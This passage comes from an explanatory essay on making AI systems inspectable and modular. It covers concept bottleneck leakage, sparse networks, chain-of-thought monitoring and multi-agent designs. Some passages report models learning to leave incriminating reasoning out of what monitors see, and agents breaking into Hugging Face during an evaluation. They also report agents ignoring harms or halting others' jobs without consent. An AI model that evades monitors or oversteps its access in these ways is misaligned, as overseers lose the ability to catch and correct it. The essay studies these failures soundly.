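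ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

A radiologist can change any of the ten scores. Suppose f were 0.6 × narrowing + 0.5 × spurs, and g gave one patient a score of 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs. The predicted grade would be 1.6. If the radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, the grade drops to 0.6. Nobody has to retrain the network, and the correction affects no other patient.

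Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the network's scores with radiologists' readings. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. They also used simple probes to look for the same concepts in the internal state of an ordinary network trained only to predict grades. The probes had a typical error of 0.68 on the concepts, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck, so building the concepts in did better on the first test for an intervention point.

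The loss of capability depended on the task. In a second experiment, the network had to identify 200 bird species through 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour.

| Training method | X-ray error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| g and f together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| g first, then f on g's scores | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| g and f separately, f on the true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |

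The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the x-rays, and one version needed only a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. But radiologists define the arthritis grade by these same concepts, so the task suited the design unusually well. The 112 bird attributes presumably leave out some of what distinguishes one species from another. The bottleneck models still did better when Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto backgrounds that no longer matched their species, getting 48 to 50% wrong compared with 62.7% for the ordinary network.

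Training g and f together recovered most of the lost accuracy on the birds, but correcting the concept scores then helped less than when g and f were trained separately. Joint training minimizes the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. In one x-ray model with a very small λ, replacing the network's scores with the true values made the grades slightly worse, because f had learned to use the scores for something other than the concepts they were named after.

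### Leakage

This problem is called leakage. A concept score is usually a probability, and its exact value can carry information that the concept's name doesn't cover. Suppose the hospital's dosing network has to output the probability that a patient has weak kidneys. It could output 0.10 for healthy patients of the disfavoured insurer and 0.12 for other healthy patients. A doctor would read both numbers as "no" and find nothing to correct, while f could learn to lower the dose whenever it receives 0.10.

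*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is the remaining uncertainty about the answer y, in bits, c is the plain yes-or-no concept and ĉ is the score. If half of the patients with healthy kidneys get a low dose and "healthy" gives no hint about which half, the first term for these patients is 1 bit. If the decimals settle the matter, the second term is 0, and a whole bit has leaked.

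Leakage can make useless concepts look useful. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) discusses a network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even using concepts for only two of the ten digits, one odd and one even. If the concepts were perfect yes-or-no answers, the network could classify those two digits correctly but would have to guess the other eight, which gives 60% accuracy. It can do better with probabilities, because the other digits resemble those two to different degrees, so the two scores preserve some information about a digit's shape. Networks can reach high accuracy this way even when the concepts are irrelevant to the answer.

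Rounding every score to yes or no removes the decimals, but if g and f still train together, training may turn some of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten yes-or-no concepts into a code. Training f only on the true concepts, as in the last row of the table, is safer because f never sees the extra information and can't learn to depend on it. Both precautions tend to reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues also tried a milder one on the birds, giving f probabilities instead of unlimited raw scores. The error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, but corrections worked better.

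Other designs give up some control to gain accuracy. One adds a bypass from the input straight to the answer, which lets the network use information that nobody named. If a radiologist deletes a bone spur from the scores, the spur may still affect the grade through the bypass. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts such bypasses as a form of leakage. Another design replaces each score with a list of numbers. According to *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), this design tends to leak even more.

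Engineers can at least test for the problem. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes one test that shuffles the concepts, after which a model that relies on their meaning should do no better than chance. A second test compares a model's accuracy on its own concept scores with its accuracy on the true concepts. If accuracy is lower with the true concepts, the model was relying on something else. The paper's own design passed both tests, while an established one, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

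All these designs need people to list the concepts in advance, and usually to label thousands of examples. Radiologists already had such a list for knees, but labels for a model's motives are as hard to get for these designs as for gradient routing.

### Softmax linear units

Engineers can also make a network easier to read without choosing the concepts, by limiting how many of its parts can be active or connected. An early attempt at Anthropic changed the activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual rule with

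SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × exp(xᵢ) / Σ exp(xⱼ), summed over all neurons j in the layer

which makes the neurons in a layer compete. Take a layer with four neurons. If a concept gives one neuron an input of 4 and the others 0, the first neuron's output is 3.8. If the concept is spread over all four neurons with an input of 1 each, each output is only 0.25. Training therefore has a reason to give a concept its own neuron.

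Elhage and colleagues asked people to judge 600 neurons from models of up to 50 billion parameters, without telling them which neurons came from the new design. The share with an apparent meaning rose from 35% to 60% with the new design. At first, the new models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30 to 50% smaller. Adding a step that rescaled each layer's output eliminated this loss in performance, but perhaps partly by letting the network bypass the restriction. When no neuron dominates, rescaling amplifies the faint activations, so later layers can again read concepts spread over many neurons.

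The researchers suspected that SoLU had made some features easier to read and hidden others more deeply. Someone who looked only at the strong activations could then wrongly believe they understood the whole layer. SoLU is now mainly of historical interest, because Arora and colleagues found that ordinary neurons give about as sparse a description of a network as sparse autoencoder features do.

### Networks with few connections

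Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) restricted the connections between neurons instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. The input and output are the same as in any language model, but each neuron can read from and write to only a few places in the running state.

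To see whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they froze as much of the model as they could at its average activation while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right choice. The remaining circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same pre-training loss.

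The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either type. Another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines which mark the model writes. An engineer could change any of these parts. But the main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only 9 of them, so changing one might also affect something else.

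The researchers predicted a failure by reading another circuit. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give only 0.02, so the model should misclassify a nested list as flat if the list is long enough. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. An engineer who understands a circuit this well can find a fault before a test exposes it.

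A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single weights. In an ordinary network, one weight can do different things in many circuits. In the sparse models, a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights each had a meaning of their own, far more than in the dense comparison models. Since the zero weights need no explanation, interpreting these non-zero weights accounts for a large part of the network.

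Training can't easily get around this restriction, because the software removes the extra weights even when keeping them would reduce the loss. But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier. Their method also hasn't yet produced readable models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, a tiny fraction of what Kimi K3 uses for every token. Even in the small models, some concepts were still spread over several parts of the circuits for harder tasks.

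Gao and colleagues found that making a model wider without adding non-zero weights made it both more capable and easier to read. They also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. They propose training such sparse models only on important behaviour, such as deception or refusal. If the translation is accurate, engineers could study that behaviour in the sparse model while people continue to use the ordinary one.

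### Chain of thought as an accidental interface

The chain of thought is the readable channel that laboratories now rely on most. Developers had language models write out their reasoning to get better answers, and the written reasoning turned out to be useful for supervision as well.

A transformer's written reasoning is informative because of how the model computes. During one pass, information moves up through the layers and can't return to the bottom. To use a result from the top layer in a further calculation, the model has to write a token and read it back as input. Suppose a model has 40 layers and a problem takes 200 steps, each of which needs one layer and the result of the step before. The model needs at least five passes, and written tokens have to carry the intermediate results between them. If the vocabulary has 131,072 tokens, each token can carry at most 17 bits, far less than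 the thousands of numbers in the model's running state. People can usually follow what the model writes because it learned to write from human text.

A person, or a second model acting as a monitor, can read this text and stop an action before it does damage. The o3 checkpoint that broke its promise often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning, where a monitor could have seen it. But a model may be able to solve an easy problem in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites evidence that written reasoning becomes a necessary part of the computation once a task is difficult enough. The protection therefore depends on dangerous tasks being hard for the model, and fewer tasks are hard for more capable models.

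In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called monitoring a model's written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". Changes to the rewards in reinforcement learning could remove this opportunity. If developers penalise a model for writing down a bad intention, it may learn to keep acting on the intention without writing it down. New architectures could also remove the opportunity by letting a model reason in its internal state instead of in words.

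*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways in which monitoring can fail. The text may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form that nobody can understand, or the monitor may misread a clear text. The paper considers missing information especially serious, because no improvement to the monitor can make up for it. The amount of useful information can be written in the same way as leakage:

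I = H(b | prompt) − H(b | prompt, reasoning)

where b is what the model goes on to do. If a model keeps its promise in half of all runs with the same prompt, the prompt leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Reasoning that always reveals the decision removes the whole bit. Reasoning that has no connection with the decision removes nothing, however clearly the model writes.

### Newer models write down less

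Chains of thought are now becoming less informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day GPT-6 Astra was released, the model is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes the decrease in monitorability as "substantial" and reports it across most output lengths.

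OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and it considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on reading the chain of thought, a model that writes down less of its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved the same.

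The trend extends beyond OpenAI. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 also depends less on written reasoning. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Mythos and the publicly available Fable are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so the change presumably affects ordinary users' conversations too.

Part of the explanation may be architectural. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, running the same layers several times before the model writes a token. On the 200-step problem, a model that could run its 40 layers five times in a row would not have to write anything down between passes. *Astra is hard to monitor* also discusses OpenAI's use of the technique, but warns that some people have read too much into it. It adds that Astra can do much more than Sol without any written reasoning, which would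 weaken monitoring whatever the cause.

### Keeping the channel informative

Concept scores leak and models leave reasoning unwritten because training favours whatever lowers the loss or raises the reward, whether or not people can read the result. A readable channel therefore stays informative only while training does not reward bypassing it. In the first x-ray models with a high λ, leaking information through the scores could do little to lower the loss, because the penalty for wrong concepts was large. Language models wrote out their reasoning on hard problems because they could not solve them otherwise.

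Developers can train models explicitly for monitorability. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that this made models' reasoning more informative across several settings, including in models whose monitorability had already declined. It is too early to know whether the improvement would survive further training or hold in a model that was trying to evade its monitor. Such training encourages a model to write more if it rewards reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's behaviour, but rewarding reasoning that looks harmless encourages the model to leave things out.

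OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's external use that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Until recently, however, developers did not have to trade capability for written reasoning, because it made models better at their tasks. Concept labels and sparse weights never had this advantage in general, which is one reason so few large systems use them. As models learn to do more without writing, a developer who insists on written reasoning may have to accept a slower or weaker model. Written reasoning could then become a safety measure that competition gives developers a reason to drop, like the restriction of the dosing network to weight and kidney function.

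## Systems assembled from several bounded components

Training shapes concept scores and written reasoning along with everything else in a network. The interface between two separate programs is easier to control because ordinary code determines what may pass through it. Several researchers have therefore proposed building advanced AI from many components with limited jobs, even if each component is a network that nobody fully understands. This applies the idea behind Neural Module Networks to whole systems.

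### Bounded services and separately trained steps

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed the best-known design of this kind, Comprehensive AI Services. A service does a bounded task with bounded resources and then stops. A superhuman translator, for example, would need to know an enormous amount about the world, but each of its jobs would end with a finished text. The services are "comprehensive" because one of them develops new services. Drexler argued that together they could do everything people want from a single superintelligent agent, without any component pursuing open-ended goals.

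He expected safety to come from controls that engineers can use without understanding a network's internals. They can limit the information a component receives, use a small model to limit how much it can store, and restore a saved copy after each job so that it remembers nothing. They can also test each component on its own, and have independent systems compete and check each other's work. A hospital could buy one service that proposes doses and another, from a different supplier, that checks them for mistakes.

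Drexler did not think this would solve the whole problem. Anyone with access to such services could use them to build a dangerous agent, and he saw "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He also warned that coupled services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

Each of Drexler's services has a clear job, but its developers may still train it purely on results. *The spectrum* (2022), from the research organisation Ought, recommends a stricter approach, which is to supervise process instead of outcomes. Developers would divide a task into steps that make sense on their own, then train each step on human demonstrations or feedback for that step alone. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each study was a randomised trial on similar people, discard the weak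 ones and summarise the rest. Because nobody would train it on whether its readers later felt better, it would have no outcome measure to game, and it could work on questions whose outcomes take decades to arrive.

Ought's argument depends on training the parts separately, since joint training can make a part's name less accurate, as it did with concept scores. In MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go and chess, the network that predicts how the position will change was trained with two others to choose rewarding moves. Its predictions therefore don't have to be anything a person would recognise as a position, even though the network looks like a model of the game.

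There is a simple reason why developers are tempted to train the parts together. Let θ₁* and θ₂* be the parameters that two parts get from separate training, and let L be the loss of the whole system. Then

min over θ₁ and θ₂ of L(θ₁, θ₂) ≤ L(θ₁*, θ₂*)

because joint training can choose from all the possible settings, including the separate ones. On any single measure, the best jointly trained system is at least as good. Ought expected this to put steady pressure on modular systems until their parts no longer made sense in isolation, and conceded that vision and language processing had already gone that way.

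So far, developers have mostly given in to the pressure to train on outcomes rather than supervise the process. Reasoning models such as o3 learned largely through reinforcement learning on whole tasks, with a grader scoring the results. Process supervision is still used in reward models that score each step of an answer, and in products that follow a fixed procedure, such as Elicit, the literature review tool that Ought spun off as a separate company in 2023.

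### Written objectives and proofs

Two other designs concentrate on the part of the system that decides what counts as a good result. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, described one of them in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). His agent has six modules: perception, a world model that predicts the effects of actions, a short-term memory, an actor that proposes actions, a cost module, and a configurator that adjusts the others to the task. The cost of a state s is

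C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

Designers write the intrinsic cost, and learning cannot change it. The critic learns to predict future intrinsic costs. The actor searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted states have the lowest total cost.

LeCun expects the fixed costs to provide safety by acting as guardrails on every plan. If engineers add a cost for harming a frail patient, it applies at the next decision without retraining, just as a change to the dosing planner's utility function would. But the state s comes from a learned perception module and a learned world model, and if neither represents frailty, the new cost can't distinguish frail patients from others. The critic can also learn the wrong thing, as the critic in CoinRun did when it learned to expect reward at a location.

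Parts of this design now work. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned from more than a million hours of video, and used it to control robot arms. The robot predicts the result of each possible movement and picks the one whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. This is LeCun's planning loop, but its only objective is to match the picture, and it has no guardrails. LeCun left Meta around the end of 2025 to start a company that builds world models. The most capable systems of 2026 are still language models with learned policies.

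*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design with three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification in that world model. People or simple software can check the proof, so people don't need to trust the network that chose the actions.

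The drug-dosing network shows what such a proof would cover. Suppose a patient takes a dose d at regular intervals, the drug spreads through V litres of fluid, and a fraction r of it remains when the next dose is due. After many doses, the peak concentration approaches

c = d / (V(1 − r))

The specification might require c to stay below 30 milligrams per litre. If the world model assumes that V is at least 35 and r at most 0.5, and a line of code limits d to 500 milligrams, then the proof shows that c can never exceed 28.6, whatever dose the network proposes. But in a patient with failing kidneys r might be 0.75, and a 500-milligram dose would then lead to a concentration of 57, because the proof, though still valid, relies on a world model that is wrong about this patient.

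The guarantee is therefore only as good as the world model and the specification, and people can misstate a specification as easily as any other written goal. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on the approach in a programme directed by Dalrymple. Progress in AI helps the verifier most. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later restatement of his views, Drexler expects advanced models to write software with proofs that it is correct. Nobody has a comparable way to produce a reliable mathematical model of a hospital, let alone of a society, so the approach is most promising in settings that are simple to describe, such as parts of aircraft control.

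### The objection that integrated agents will win

All four designs restrict how a system may divide up its work, and a competitor without the restriction may do better. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AI systems that only give information to people will lose to systems that act, because a tool that waits for a person to approve each step is slower. An agent can also choose what to look at, which experiments to run and how to spend its computation, so it learns and does more.

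In *Comments on CAIS*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed Drexler's report with him at length, argues that each service becomes harder to make safe as it becomes more powerful, but that weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo doubted that many tasks divide cleanly. While writing his comments, for example, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and this impression kept changing. It is hard to see how one service could hold such an understanding and pass it to another that writes essays. He accepted that an advanced AI might be modular, but he objected to requiring modules that people specify or can at least understand, because he thought people were not clever enough to know how the best cognitive structures work. He also pointed out that if any part that does useful computation counted as a service,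 each lobe of the human brain would count as one too.

Ngo also asked who would combine the services. Choosing the right ones for an unfamiliar task requires a broad understanding of the world, and monitoring a long plan requires a component that works on long timescales. If this overseer has goals of its own, it can use all the other services to pursue them. Companies would also be under pressure to remove people from decisions. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's advice, the company has little reason to keep one, and might give the system an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous. Ngo still thought that a superintelligent collection of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a unified agent, and mainly doubted that it would stay competitive.

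### What today's agents are made of

Drexler replies in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that compound systems, in which software combines several models, tools and stores of data, already dominate. In a typical agent, a program runs a language model in a loop, passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, note that coding products now include teams of agents that share a list of tasks, and that OpenAI used many agents together to get its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about fluids. But they also cite evidence that a single agent often does as well as a team of copies of itself, and a comparison of 260 configurations in which coordination reduced accuracy on tasks whose steps depend on each other.

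The success of compound systems only partly answers the objection. Drexler imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but has since acknowledged that one general-purpose network can provide many of them. In today's assemblies, the planner, the programmer and the reviewer are often the same model with different instructions. Planning then fails the third test for an intervention point, because components other than the planner, such as the programmer, could also plan.

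Permissions are a better place to intervene. If the surrounding software gives an agent no tool for writing files, the agent cannot write files through that software, whatever its network has learned. Engineers can find the permission, change it for one agent only, and expect it to stay in place after further training. As with the limit on doses, the guarantee covers only what the code can express. The code also has to be secure, since a capable agent may look for a way around it.

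Using copies of one model also weakens the checks that Drexler counted on. If each of three reviewers misses 10% of faults and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same fault only 0.1% of the time. If they all miss the same faults, 10% will still go unnoticed. Drexler recognised this and called diversity essential. An experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) shows that diversity can help. Groups of nine agents had to choose between services with limited capacity. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number as an extra input, and in another they received different numbers. The numbers used across all the groups were the same in both conditions. With two of the models, the agents also chose each service about equally often overall, yet the groups given different numbers wasted less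 capacity.

Copies may also cooperate when they should not. Drexler expected collusion between AI systems to be fragile, because designers can give them competing roles and restrict their communication. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Paliskara and colleagues list this among the serious harms that groups of agents have already caused. The incident is not a fair test of Drexler's design, because the agents shared the goal of solving a security task and did not have the competing roles he recommends.

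### Safe components that are unsafe together

Testing each component separately can miss dangers that arise when components interact, even without collusion. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can reach a forbidden outcome together even when neither can reach it alone.

Suppose the hospital uses two agents. One can read patient records, a capability we can call u₁. The other can send messages to people outside the hospital, u₂. The forbidden outcome f is that a patient's record leaves the hospital, and it requires both capabilities:

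{u₁, u₂} → f

Spera defines the closure of a set of capabilities, cl(A), as everything that someone who starts with A can eventually reach by applying such rules. A set is safe if its closure does not contain f. For the two agents,

cl({u₁}) = {u₁}

cl({u₂}) = {u₂}

cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}

Separate tests correctly show that the first agent has no way to send anything and that the second has nothing confidential to send. But if the agents can exchange files, together they can leak the record.

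The proof depends on rules that require more than one capability. If every rule required only one, anything the pair could reach would already be within reach of one of the agents, and combining safe agents would always be safe. Rules with several conditions are common in practice. Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using tools and found at least one such rule in 42.6% of them. Most are presumably harmless, like Spera's example of a travel system that can book a flight only when it has both a price and a visa check.

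Spera, who has a provisional patent on the method, acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security experts have studied such combinations for decades. The claim that better component design cannot fix the problem is too strong. If the second agent could write only to addresses inside the hospital, the leak would be impossible. But that agent's designer would need to know that it will work alongside an agent with access to records, so testing one component in isolation cannot show whether the combination is safe.

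*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jones and colleagues showing that an attacker can use individually safe language models together to carry out harmful tasks that none of them can reliably do alone.

The theorem also suggests a remedy. Every subset of a safe set is safe, so engineers don't need to test all 511 groupings of nine agents. They can put all nine agents' capabilities together and compute the closure once, which takes time roughly proportional to the size of the list of rules. But getting that list is difficult for some systems. In a hand-written system, engineers can work out what each module can do from its interface. They can list a language model's tools in the same way, but nobody has a complete list of what the model itself can do with them. The theorem applies equally to both kinds of system, but the remedy works much better for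 hand-written parts.

### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

Spera's agents fail because of what they can do together, whereas Srinivasan and colleagues studied teams that could have produced a safer result but did not. They gave the same programming tasks to a single agent and to a team of nine, all running on the same model. In the team, a manager divided the work into eight parts, one for each programmer, and the programmers could not talk to each other directly.

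One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The test set had 100 patients, 28 with sepsis. A program that stayed within the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and the researchers compared the teams' choices with those of the single agent.

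The second task was to build a program that recommends news articles. The program had a limit on misinformation and a target for views, and these two requirements also conflicted. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the average team and a single agent running on the same model, for the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles free of misinformation.

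| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about −5 | −12 to −17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about −1 | −12 to −17 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Tests of a single agent are therefore weak evidence of how a team of the same agents will behave, and a team that does well on one task may not do well on the next.

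Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have seen in emergencies when each bystander leaves it to the others to help. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, and so less likely to notice that it missed patients. When they did notice, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to another agent. Each agent was following instructions sensibly, since a programmer who rewrites colleagues' work without permission can also do damage.

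To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers compared sepsis runs in which agents had behaved alike. Across all the models, a single agent caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than a team. Among runs that were alike in whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference was only 3.9 points. The three behaviours thus account for about 84% of the gap:

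(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 0.84

This figure may be somewhat too high because the language model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. On the news task, the behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

The remedies provide stronger evidence because the researchers changed the teams themselves. Reviews by colleagues, the manager or dedicated reviewers did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models. Two other changes worked better. In one, the manager made one programmer the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and authority to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. The specification did not make agents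 test more, but it seems to have made each of them more cautious within their own part. Combining the safety lead and the specification was the most reliable remedy. It brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task with every model. On the news task, teams with both changes fell clearly short of a single agent only with Opus 4.6, by 8 points.

The researchers found a similar pattern when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some of them for unethical requests such as evading sanctions. An independent ethics lead also helped on this task. The other models had smaller gaps. All five models came from Anthropic, so it is unclear how far the results apply to other developers' models.

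Parnas described a module as an assignment of responsibility. The manager in these teams assigned responsibility for eight parts, but not for any property of the whole program. Whether the program misses too many patients depends on all the parts together, so nobody can judge it by reviewing a single part. The safety lead takes responsibility for such properties, but can do so only because that agent may inspect and change everything. This gives some support to Ngo, who expected an assembly to need an overseer with a broad role. The designers then have to make sure this agent is safe, which is much the same problem they would have had with a single agent.

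### Agents that work for different people

The agents in those teams shared a task. Paliskara and colleagues instead studied groups in which each agent acts for a different person and all the agents depend on one resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. They compared these groups with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everybody. The study covers 77 scenarios in four settings, and the coordinator did better in all four settings.

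The gap between the teams and the coordinator was largest when agents for 4 to 16 researchers shared a budget too small for all their jobs. Teams running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. When the teams couldn't communicate, they achieved 7%. Larger teams did worse partly because more of their agents did nothing. Among teams running on Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models had the opposite problem and stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running on Opus 5 never did.

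Communication did not always help. At the clinic, agents for urgent patients had to get appointments in a full calendar by moving routine ones. In the runs that allow a direct comparison, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases when the agents could not send messages and in 69.5% when they could. The agents could read shared notes about the patients in both conditions. Instructions to insist on a same-day appointment, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending a call raised the teams' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator succeeded in 84.3% of cases, although it seems to have worked without the extra instructions. Much of the teams' shortfall at the clinic therefore came from missing rules, which separate agents could follow once they had them.

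An ordinary software check fixed some failures of coordination between agents. The agents filled a shared food order or booked a trip together, and one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Other agents almost always sent this request to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of runs that agent placed the order before the message had reached it. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had failed. With Opus 5, 45.5% succeeded on a second attempt with no changes. Allowing only a lead to place the order raised this to just 47.4%, as the lead could still act too early. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, 73.1% succeeded.

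Like the line that limits doses to 500 milligrams, this block works with any model, but it depends on someone being in charge of the ordering platform. Paliskara and colleagues point out that many groups of agents will form without a designer, when people send their own agents into the same code repository or booking system. In those cases, there may be nobody with the authority to appoint a lead or add a rule.

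## Cars and aircraft: both designs in use

Engineers have built both modular systems and end-to-end networks to drive cars, so we can compare the designs on the same task and on real accidents. In a smaller example from aircraft, researchers replaced a large table of precomputed advice with trained networks, then tried to prove that the networks behaved correctly.

### Pipelines and end-to-end networks

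A traditional self-driving system is a pipeline of four modules. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a label such as "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will go next. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Some of these modules may be trained networks, but people decided what each one does and what it passes on. In a pure end-to-end system, a single network takes in raw sensor data and produces the steering commands.

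Engineers can log everything that passes between the modules of a pipeline and test each module separately. For example, they can run perception on recorded drives and compare its output with labels that people have checked. Planning is harder to test, since a recording can't show how other drivers would have reacted to a different manoeuvre. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that simulators don't fully solve this problem, because a simulator may match reality for one planner but not for the next. The new planner might make a strange move that confuses human drivers in a way the simulator doesn't reproduce.

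With an end-to-end network, engineers can log what the cameras recorded and what the car did, and they can replay the scene in a simulator, but they have no intermediate list of objects to check. To correct a fault, they usually add examples and retrain the network, and as in Brooks's case of the taped stop sign, they can't be sure what else will change. In a pipeline, they can often edit one rule or retrain one module.

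### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what Uber's software did in the last six seconds before the impact.

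| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
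| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency |

The sensors worked, and the system tracked the woman from 5.6 seconds before impact until the crash. Her successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road. But whenever perception changed an object's label, prediction discarded the object's earlier positions. Without them it had no way to measure speed, so the software usually treated the object as stationary. If the label lasted long enough for a track to form, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It could predict that a person would cross outside a crosswalk only if it had labelled them a pedestrian continuously, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

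The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 miles per hour. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding in such cases, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently without need. During that second it gave the operator no warning. Afterwards it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

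Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so reaching full braking would have taken 7/5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained. The more important failure came earlier, when the prediction system discarded the woman's track.

#### What Uber repaired

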